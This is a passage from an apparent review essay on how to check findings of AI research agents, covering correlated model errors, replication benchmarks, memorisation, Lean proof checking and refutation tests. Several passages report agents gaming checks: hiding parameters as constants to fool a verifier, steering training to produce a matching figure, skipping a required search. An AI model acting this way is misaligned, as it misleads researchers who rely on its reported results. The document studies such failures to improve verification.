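Discussion made the models' shared error harder to detect. After three rounds in which the models read and revised each other's answers, the spread within a group fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Gao and Xiao's financial agents had similarly converged after reading the same top-rated reports. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models on one kind of question, so the 91% figure can't be assumed to apply to research agents. Kim's experiment, though, shows a similar split between random and shared error. Repeating the simulation reduced the random error in the figure of 207 but did not correct for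 the missing ions.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

For both *NIBench* claims described above, comparing Claude's results with GPT-6 Astra's would have revealed a disagreement that three runs of either model alone did not. An obvious remedy for shared errors is to repeat the work with a model from another company. How much this helps depends on how often the two models are wrong in the same way.

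*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 of the models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, but accuracy mattered more, and accurate models tended to share their mistakes even when different companies had built them.

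Some shared errors may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every good model will be marked wrong on it, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's few errors. A tempting wrong option has a similar effect. But a shared error caused by a tempting option is just as misleading as one caused by similar training to a laboratory that wants to know whether it can trust agreement.

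Later studies found that models' errors also overlapped strongly on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

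Hossain and colleagues' ten judges ran on fairly small open models and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also asked three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two answers. These models were far more accurate than the open ones, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the effective-number formula the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

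| Judges, on the same 400 pairs of answers | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| All 11 models in the two rows above | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's Gemini models were among themselves (0.40).

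A company's name is therefore a poor guide to independence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditing model from another family did not share fewer errors with the model it checked than one from the same family did, although the researchers had expected it to. The auditor helped most in the arrangement where its errors overlapped least with those of the model it checked. The comparison included only six arrangements, but it suggests choosing a second model by measuring how its errors differ from the first model's on problems with known answers.

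All these studies used short questions, forecasts or judgements. A research agent makes many choices over hours or days and can test its own ideas, so two long runs on different models may share fewer errors than two short answers do, or more if both runs rely on the same faulty database. Kim says the natural next test of the materials experiment is to use a second model. A different model might have questioned the copper structure, but it would have got the same false capacity from the file.

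### When mixing models helps

The last row of the table shows the benefit of mixing leading and small models. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only about 0.07, so adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the three best judges alone still did better. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group had the most accurate majority vote. More independent information evidently helps, but not always enough to make up for weaker judges.

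*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) offers some further support, though its evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only 15 language models. It trained a statistical model to combine their predictions. The weight the statistical model gave each language model correlated with how much that model's errors differed from the others' (rank correlation 0.48), and hardly at all with its accuracy.

How much models differ also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini correlated at 0.38 to 0.50 on finding short routes between 100 points, but at −0.45 to −0.20 on a molecule-design task. A correlation measured on exam questions may therefore be a poor estimate for chemistry.

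Software engineers have long used a similar method, *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is accepted. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and voting among programs from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference. No pair of models beat the best single model, so a laboratory may gain more by using that model than by collecting votes.

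*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used a task closer to the work of research agents, since each agent had to write a complete program. Ron and colleagues repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 people to write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. They obtained 48 working versions from agents built on several companies' models and ran each on a million random tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

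Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, but none of the 17,296 possible groups of three failed more than 419. Two sound programs can outvote one with an unusual fault, so voting prevents most of the failures caused by mistakes that only one agent makes.

The remaining failures came mainly from mistakes that several agents made. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three programming languages. When at least two of the three programs in a group used the wrong circle, the majority gave the wrong answer.

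## Deriving the result again by an independent route

Comparing two programs that both use the wrong circle cannot reveal that mistake, but it can reveal a typing error in either one. Whether two routes to a result are independent depends on which error is in question. A second route is independent *with respect to a particular error* if it could have given a different result even though that error produced the first one. If the second route would have given the same result anyway, its agreement is no evidence that the first route is free of the error.

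### Why varied evidence can count for more

Philosophers of science call a result *robust* when scientists can obtain it by several different means. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) recounts philosopher William Wimsatt's simple argument for trusting such results. If each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them mislead is *p*^*n*. Three methods that each mislead 20% of the time would therefore all mislead only 0.8% of the time.

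In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that several sources are not always better than one. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one supports the claim with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. If a source is reliable with probability *r*, two favourable reports have these likelihood ratios:

one source, twice: 1 + *r* / [(1 − *r*)*a*²]

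two separate sources: (1 + *r* / [(1 − *r*)*a*])²

With *r* and *a* both at 0.2, the ratio is 7.25 for a single source reporting twice and 5.06 for two independent sources. The single source's reports are stronger evidence because an unreliable source would rarely support the claim twice, so the second report makes it more likely that the source is reliable.

This advantage disappears if an unreliable source always repeats its first answer, as when fifteen of Kim's methane agents got the same false capacity from one damaged crystal file. Two reports then have a ratio of 2.25, the same as one report.

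Schupbach argues that probabilistic independence poorly describes how scientists choose varied evidence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He wondered whether their unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, in case the motion might come from a vital force in living matter, and they also moved. These experiments shared the water and most other conditions, so if one was misleading, the others probably were as well, yet Brown learned something from each.

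On Schupbach's account, a new method strengthens the case for an explanation when it can rule out a rival that earlier results had not. The favoured explanation has to lead us to expect the same result from the new method, and the rival a different one. In the study of Brownian motion, testing mineral dust met this criterion, because a vital force might explain motion in pollen but not in stone. Testing a tenth kind of pollen would have added very little. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that the motion came from within the fluid.

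In the methane search, rebuilding the structure from the published crystal and simulating it again would meet Schupbach's criterion. The capacity would stay high if the material were truly exceptional, but not if its original score came from missing ions.

A made-up example shows how the value of a rerun depends on what it changes. Suppose that after a first result, a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the other possible explanations are a bug in the code (20%), a chance pattern in the sample (20%) and wrong labels (10%). A true claim always gives the same result again, while each other explanation has a 10% chance of doing so in a test designed to detect it. If new code gives the same result on the same data, the probability that the claim is true rises to 61%. A third version of the code that agrees raises it only to 62%. If the second version is instead run on a new sample and gives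 the same result, the probability rises from 61% to 78%. If the result also holds after the data are correctly relabelled, it reaches 91%.

Researchers can only design a test for a rival explanation they have thought of, and none of Kim's agents thought of missing ions.

### What to change

Here is what changing each part of the methane study could expose:

| Change | In the methane study | Error it could expose | Error it would leave |
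|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A newly written simulation program using the same rules | A bug in the first program | The missing ions |
| Method | A simulation that lets the framework flex | A false assumption that it is rigid | The missing ions |
| Data | The structure rebuilt from the published crystal, with its ions | Damage to the database entry | A mistake in the simulation rules |
| Instrument | Methane measured in a real sample | A false prediction by the simulation | An impure sample or a faulty gauge |
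| Model | An agent built on another company's model | One model's habit of explaining away warning signs | The false capacity computed from the file |
| Investigator | A chemist who decides afresh what to check | An assumption that the agents share | A mistaken belief common among chemists |

Changing the instrument helps only if the instrument causes the error. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes, which biologists named mesosomes. Schupbach cites the case because the bags appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, and scientists concluded that the preparation had created them. A second microscope would have shown the same bags in the same prepared sample.

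Agreement between routes that differ in nearly everything can rule out many errors at once. Perrin argued that atoms exist from the agreement among thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Routes are also less likely to agree by luck on a number than on the direction of an effect, because there are many wrong numbers but only two directions.

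If a rerun changes everything and its result disagrees with the original, nobody can tell which change caused the disagreement. It then makes sense to go back and change one part at a time.

### Writing the code again from the paper

Of these changes, researchers have studied new code the most in agents. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduced an early test, AutoExperiment, in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took four machine-learning papers that others had already replicated, removed one to five functions from the published code, and deleted the numerical results from the paper's text. Agents then rewrote the missing functions with the help of the paper. An agent passed a task if every experiment that used the missing functions came out within 5% of the original code's result.

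With one function missing, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6%, and with five missing most agents passed almost none. Much of the drop comes from requiring every function to be right. An agent that gets each function right 36.5% of the time, independently, would get two right only 13% of the time. Tasks with more missing functions also had more experiments to pass. The scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful because it lets researchers control how much the second route shares with the first.

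*Read the Paper, Write the Code* describes a test in which agents got none of the original code. The researchers chose 48 papers in economics and political science whose published code was known to reproduce the results. For each paper, a language model wrote a description of the methods without the findings. An agent received this description, the original data and copies of the results tables with the numbers removed, and wrote a new program to fill in each table. The agents worked in Python, while the original authors had mostly used Stata or R, so the test could also reveal differences between statistics packages.

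The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenCode, produced coefficients (estimated sizes of effects) with the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%, so matching signs are much weaker evidence than they seem. More than 80% of the agent's coefficients fell within the published 95% confidence intervals, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. These figures leave out the 19% of coefficients for which it produced no usable number. If those count as failures, it matched the published sign for about 74%.

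In a simpler harness, the same model matched the sign 78% of the time. It also did far less work, averaging 8 minutes and $1.11 per paper, compared with 35 minutes and $7.54 in OpenCode. An agent may therefore fail to re-derive a result just because it stopped too early.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) sets a less well-defined task. Its test, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to produce the figure from its own experiment. Many of the original experiments were much larger, so the agent often has to design a smaller one that still tests the claim. A judging agent with access to the original figure then scores the attempt, considering how similar the figures look, whether the experiment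 tests the claim, and whether the agent being tested cheated.

The researchers trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday directs GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the 68 tasks kept for testing. The scores measure quality only roughly, because the judge's rankings agreed weakly with those of human experts (rank correlation 0.19). But the experts also agreed weakly with each other (0.30), and the researchers had chosen tasks on which automated judges disagreed.

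The attempts that Falck and his co-authors examined by hand are more informative here than the scores. One paper describes a system that improves its own code by evolutionary search, and the missing figure shows whether the improvements carry over to other settings. One of the rival agents skipped the search and wrote an improved system by hand. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to train a network to produce a regular signal. When training failed, it steered the network towards that signal and picked a saved version that showed it. Each attempt was likely to produce a matching figure even if its paper's claim was false, so a match would have been almost no evidence for the claim.

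All three studies used papers that people already trusted, so they estimate how often an agent reproduces a correct result but not how often it claims to reproduce a false one. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger version of Replica would include results that do not replicate, and would need judges that can recognise this. Researchers could measure the second rate by altering some of the published results and counting how often agents report a match with the altered versions.

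Success also varies between fields. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that no agent tested on the PRBench benchmark reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, and that agents on another benchmark, NatureBench, matched the published results on only a minority of tasks. According to the same paper, an older model's score is a poor guide to how a newer model will perform.

### When the numbers do not match

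A mismatch can mean that the published number is wrong, that the agent made a mistake, or that the paper left out something the agent needed. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, when a result did not match closely, another agent compared the new program with the original code to find where they diverged. The most common cause was a paper that omitted or contradicted what its code did, followed by mistakes the agents made.

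Some mismatches are no reason to doubt the finding. For example, one paper did not explain how its dataset recorded political parties, and Claude Code used the code 100 for Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly used 200. Very large mismatches often came from differences in units, as when an article reports dollars but the data are in cents.

The agents' results also varied between runs. When the researchers ran two agents three times on 20 of the papers, the overall quality of each table was fairly stable, but about half of the coefficients differed between two runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence against a paper. If 90% of published coefficients are correct, and the agent's estimate falls outside the confidence interval for 20% of the correct ones and all of the incorrect ones, then a coefficient with one mismatch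 still has a 64% chance of being correct.

It helps to have the agent commit to its result before anyone opens the original code. If the two results differ, researchers can then find the choice that caused the difference and run the analysis both ways. If the conclusion holds both ways, leaving that choice out of the paper did little harm. If it holds only one way, it depends on an unreported choice, which readers should know about even if the choice was a good one.

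Giving the agent more detail would prevent many of these mismatches, but it would also make the second route less independent. If the methods section describes a bad rule for excluding participants, an agent that follows it will exclude the same people. A laboratory that doubts the analysis itself should give the agent only the question and the data, and accept that more of the results will differ.

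### When the agent may remember the answer

An agent can match a published number by calculating it or by recalling it from the model's training data. A recalled match doesn't verify the number, because the agent would produce it whether the number was right or wrong. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) notes that newer models have memorized some of the papers in a benchmark it uses.

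One test compares the agents' results on papers from before and after the model's training cutoff. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* did this with five economics papers from each period. The agents did slightly better on the later papers, but the difference was not significant, and a sample of ten papers could reveal only a large effect. Tests in other areas have found large effects. For example, *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did much worse on programming problems published after their release or training cutoff.

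Newer papers may be harder, though. Every agent that Falck and his co-authors tested scored lower on recent papers, and they suggest this is partly because recent experiments need more computing power. To keep the difficulty constant, researchers can give the same papers to models released before and after the papers were published. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests models' taste in research ideas, makes this comparison. If the later models did better, the result would be hard to interpret, since newer models are usually better anyway, but the absence of a lead is reassuring.

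A more direct test is to change the right answer. A researcher can remove a third of the participants or swap the labels of two groups, run the original code on the altered data to get the new result, and give the same data to the agent. An agent that reports the published number instead of the new one probably remembered it. Falck and colleagues did something similar by writing 20 variants of their tasks, each with a different dataset or a different claim. No published figure existed for these variants, and Faraday still outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. However, nobody had checked the judge against human experts on tasks of this kind.

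Auditors can also look for numbers that the agent typed into its program instead of calculating from the data. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* includes such an audit, and argues that agents would find it hard to exploit a remembered result because they have to turn it into working code. That argument is convincing for exact numbers but less so for conclusions. An agent that vaguely remembers a positive effect can try several reasonable analyses and keep one that shows it. Every number in its program will come from the data, and only the trace would show the discarded attempts.

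Falck and his co-authors accept that models have been trained on some of their papers, because they want to teach the process of replication. That is reasonable for training an agent, but a laboratory that treats a match as evidence has to rule out recall. This is easiest for a new finding, because no model has been trained on it yet. A laboratory should therefore try to re-derive an important result before publishing it, without giving the second agent access to the first run's files and draft.

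### When the subject of the claim has changed

A careful re-derivation can also differ from a correct original because the thing under study has changed. This is a particular problem for research on language models, which many agents study. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations.

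They did this for 50 widely cited findings, testing each on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend of the effect against the models' release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

| Verdict | Findings | Typical examples |
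|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Preferring longer answers when judging; inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Preferring one's own answers when judging; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

An outdated finding may have been correct when it was published. "GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations in this test" is a claim about one model, so no result from GPT-6.1 Sol can contradict it. Results from newer models can contradict the much broader claim that "language models invent citations", even if the original experiment was perfect. Someone who re-derives such a finding should first decide which claim they are testing.

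The trend can help distinguish a finding that was once true from one that never was. If an effect is strong in the models from 2024 and fades in later ones, the original finding was probably right. If it is absent even from the oldest models, the original may have been wrong, or the effect may have disappeared before those models came out. Reusing the original prompts has a weakness, because newer models may have learned the answers to famous examples. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may still miscount them in other words, so a good test would include new examples of the same kind.

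Studies often make broad claims about AI on narrow evidence. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) describes an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The paper tested only ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined how old models were when studies of them appeared. The newest model in one study was about 21 days old, while another study relied on GPT-4o models about 634 days old.

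Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, argues that a behaviour is less likely to be a quirk of one model if every model in a study shows it. But if all those models come from the same year, the behaviour may still disappear in the next generation.

Researchers need the original model to check whether the original result was correct for its time, but companies often withdraw models within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists 15 models used in one study, and by August 17, 2026, its author could no longer query ten of them. One of these was Gemma 3, which the hosting service had retired in July. But Google had released Gemma 3's weights, so anyone who saved a copy can still repeat that part of the study on the same model.

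## Checks that test the claim without repeating the work

When a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the agents built on it, but some of those agents' findings are still easy to check. Suppose an agent claims that 2^67 − 1 is not prime and gives two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the claim by multiplying them, without knowing how the agent found the factors or whether it would find them again.

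If a program can check every step of a mathematical proof, it can verify the result without repeating the work of finding the proof. An empirical claim usually has no comparable check, so researchers have to look for evidence that would prove the claim wrong.

### Objects that settle a claim

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent meant mainly for problems whose answers a program can check. Over six days in October 2026, it worked on fourteen problems for about $180 in model use. One of them concerns a quantum state made of seven copies of a simpler one. Physicists try to write this state as the shortest possible sum of *stabilizer states*, which ordinary computers can simulate easily. The best published bound was twelve terms, and the agent found a sum with ten. To check this sum, one adds its terms in exact arithmetic and compares the total with the original state.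 The two are equal, so ten terms are enough.

Reruns would have been a poor test of this result. In the first session on the problem, none of the six runs improved on the record, and two of them did no search at all. Across the fourteen problems, only 39 of 104 recorded runs scored better than the solution they started from. Ganesan says that rerunning a session will produce different proposals, so for each published result he deposited the solution, the program that verifies it, the agents' notebooks and code, and hashes of the files. Others can check the results without his harness or the model.

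Checking an object like this verifies only part of what a paper may say about it. The ten-term sum proves that ten terms suffice, but not that nine are too few or that the result is new. In a later experiment, the system chose to look for the largest set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after losing any two bits. The agent that set up the task gave the record as 215 words. A second agent, instructed to audit the task, found sets of up to 223 words on a public leaderboard. Without that audit, the verifier would have correctly accepted a set of 216 words as valid, and the report would have wrongly called it a record.

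Some checks that look exact test only a sample of cases. The agent also built a neural network with only five parameters that adds two ten-digit numbers. The network passed all 10,010 test additions, out of about 10^20 possible pairs. If the test pairs were random, zero failures in 10,010 tests gives 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than about 3 pairs in 10,000. That is strong evidence, but the network could still fail on some rare pattern of digits.

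### When the verifier is at fault

A verifier is a program someone has to write, and agents are good at finding its weaknesses. In the session after the five-parameter network, an agent reported a network with one parameter. It had turned the other four into constants in the program, where the verifier didn't count them. Ganesan found four such incidents, usually within one round of proposals. In two of them, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before he noticed it in the scores, so reading those reports is an easy precaution.

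He also describes a mistake that none of the automated checks caught. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length, and the smallest known network for 31 inputs uses 180 comparisons. An agent wrote a verifier for this problem but reversed the scoring range, so smaller networks scored lower. The 180-comparison record scored 0.455, and a network with 179 comparisons would have scored 0.364.

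The verifier had passed its tests on known cases. An auditing agent had failed to fool it with 23 invalid solutions, and another agent, which never saw the verifier, wrote its own checker, whose results agreed with the verifier's. These checks tested whether the verifier accepted the right networks, which it did, but not whether it gave better networks better scores. The mistake did no harm this time because the agents never found a network with 179 comparisons. If they had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report.

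### What a proof checker establishes

A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof, and people can take years to check a long one. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. After corrections, it grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the theorem now has a *formal proof*, one broken down into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one.

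Many formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing both programs and proofs. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the rules. The kernel should reject an invalid step even if the rest of the software, including any AI system that wrote the proof, is unreliable. Lean has had a bug that undermined this guarantee, but Lean (2026) lists several kernels that different people have written in different programming languages. If a bug in one kernel lets an invalid step through, a second kernel provides an independent check.

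AI systems have made formal proofs much faster to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Formalisation also checks proofs that humans have published. According to Quanta Magazine, the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof covers tens of thousands of pages.

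Such a check can require more memory than a laptop has. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines of code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, describes an attempt to compile the proof that ran out of memory. The proof compiled only on a machine provided by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

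### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended.

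About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. This is almost no evidence about whether Lean helped. The three withdrawals go back to one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the error was more likely than not to turn up in a manuscript without code. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. In the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

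Readers still have to find out what the Lean code proves. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. The corollary is a real achievement, but the checker doesn't verify the rest of the paper.

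OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, posted in December, has a similar gap. The conjecture implies that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's usual smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying manuscripts also include the stronger claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which needs a separate check.

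### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

Even when the code does state the main theorem, it may state it wrongly. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

*a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed and would reject any proof of it.

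The more dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. If a theorem assumes that some number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows, because no such number exists. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions such inconsistent assumptions as a simple way for an AI-written proof to look convincing when it isn't. An author can also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Rute would allow this for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

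A Lean expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the claim in a few minutes, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. When Xena published its post, a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

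In that case, the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. The theorem gives a complete list of certain mathematical objects. If one definition were wrong, the list would probably omit a real object, which would make the statement false and impossible to prove. But the proof would still pass if a mistake left the theorem true but weaker, for example by making the list too broad.

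Benjamin Friedman objects that relying on Lean is still an appeal to authority. He writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This fairly describes what one mathematician knows, but it is a weaker argument against the checker, because a sceptic can rerun the check with a different kernel and read the theorem's statement, which is far less work than reading the proof.

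His point does explain why mathematicians have plenty left to do. A checker can confirm a theorem that nobody yet understands. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and leave out relevant citations, and they invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them.

### Looking for analyses that would refute a claim

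The agent in Ganesan's study also searched telescope data on about 17,000 stars for planets. A planet that passes in front of its star dims the star slightly at regular intervals. One candidate passed all the checks, and the timing of its dips in two sets of observations predicted dips in two later sets that weren't used to select it. Chance alone would produce such a match about 0.2% of the time. But two stars that eclipse each other can also cause regular dips, and the available data don't rule that out. Ganesan calls the candidate unconfirmed. He could not deposit a file that would settle the question the way the ten-term sum does.

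Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents' success in programming is a poor guide to their reliability in science. When an agent writes a program, it can run the program against tests, and each failed test rules out a wrong version. An agent analysing a fixed dataset can try many combinations of variables and models, but these mostly add plausible explanations, and only new measurements can rule out large groups of them. Faster agents therefore produce publishable claims more quickly than anyone can test them.

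Fa and Culjak conclude that scientists should treat an agent's empirical findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. For studies that don't include an experiment, they propose that each claim come with the best available attempt to refute it. An agent would look for other explanations, such as a confounding variable or a biased sample, and run the analyses most likely to refute the claim. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they could spend on another paper. Since an agent can attempt a refutation about as easily as it can produce a finding, Fa and Culjak think authors no longer have a good excuse for leaving it out. They also want journals to require code that reviewers' agents can run and attack.

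In a demonstration of how easily agents produce conflicting findings, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices, and both reached their assigned finding.

| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
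|---|---|---|---|
| Told to find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Told to find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The paper gives the second result per 1 nmol/L. On a common scale, as used here, the two findings conflict much less than they seem to. The second agent's interval is more than twice as wide as the first agent's and includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect a link this small, so it did not show that there is no link. A link this small would hardly matter on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

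A serious objection to the proposal is that an agent told to refute a claim can try analyses until one fails to detect the effect, just as an agent told to support it can try analyses until one gives a significant result. Suppose a claim is true and each reasonable analysis has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If an agent tries ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but an agent that tries enough of them could still appear to refute many true claims.

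The proposal therefore works only if a true claim would be unlikely to fail the test. The placebo test in Gao and Xiao's study of management papers meets this standard, because an action cannot affect an outcome that came before it. The set of scripts that the guest editor of the agents' journal wrote from referees' criticisms also meets it, as long as each script tests a specific suspicion. It also helps to decide before running a test which result would count against the claim, and to report every test, including those the claim passed.

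Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, as evidence that agents can do this kind of work. POPPER designs a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each new test is valid whatever the earlier ones showed, the e-values can be multiplied, so values of 4, 0.5 and 12 give 24. When there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs. The agent can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 20 without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

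But that guarantee covers only false positives caused by chance. In one error, POPPER's agent mistook a real statistical association between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell for evidence of regulation. Fa and Culjak acknowledge that POPPER leaves the main gap open because it only reanalyses existing databases. They expect agents with access to automated laboratories to close that gap eventually.

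Until then, a refutation depends on someone thinking of the right test. In the methane experiment, no agent recognised that the database entry was damaged, even when checks were enforced.

### Testing the automated reviewers

One way to make up for missing ideas is to give a reviewing agent a list of common errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed such a list for their project, in which AI systems wrote 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies between January and April 2026, because reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much. They wrote a codebook that classifies the errors such papers can contain, then measured how well 80 combinations of models and settings detect them.

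Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott mainly measure *recall*, the share of known errors that a verifier finds. They report that recall was around 30% with the first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July a model reached 99% for the first time. The lowest price of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of roughly 90 in a year.

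The 99% figure comes from papers with a single known error, and recall drops when a paper contains several. Agents' papers often contain several errors. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, many submissions had more than one kind of fault. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

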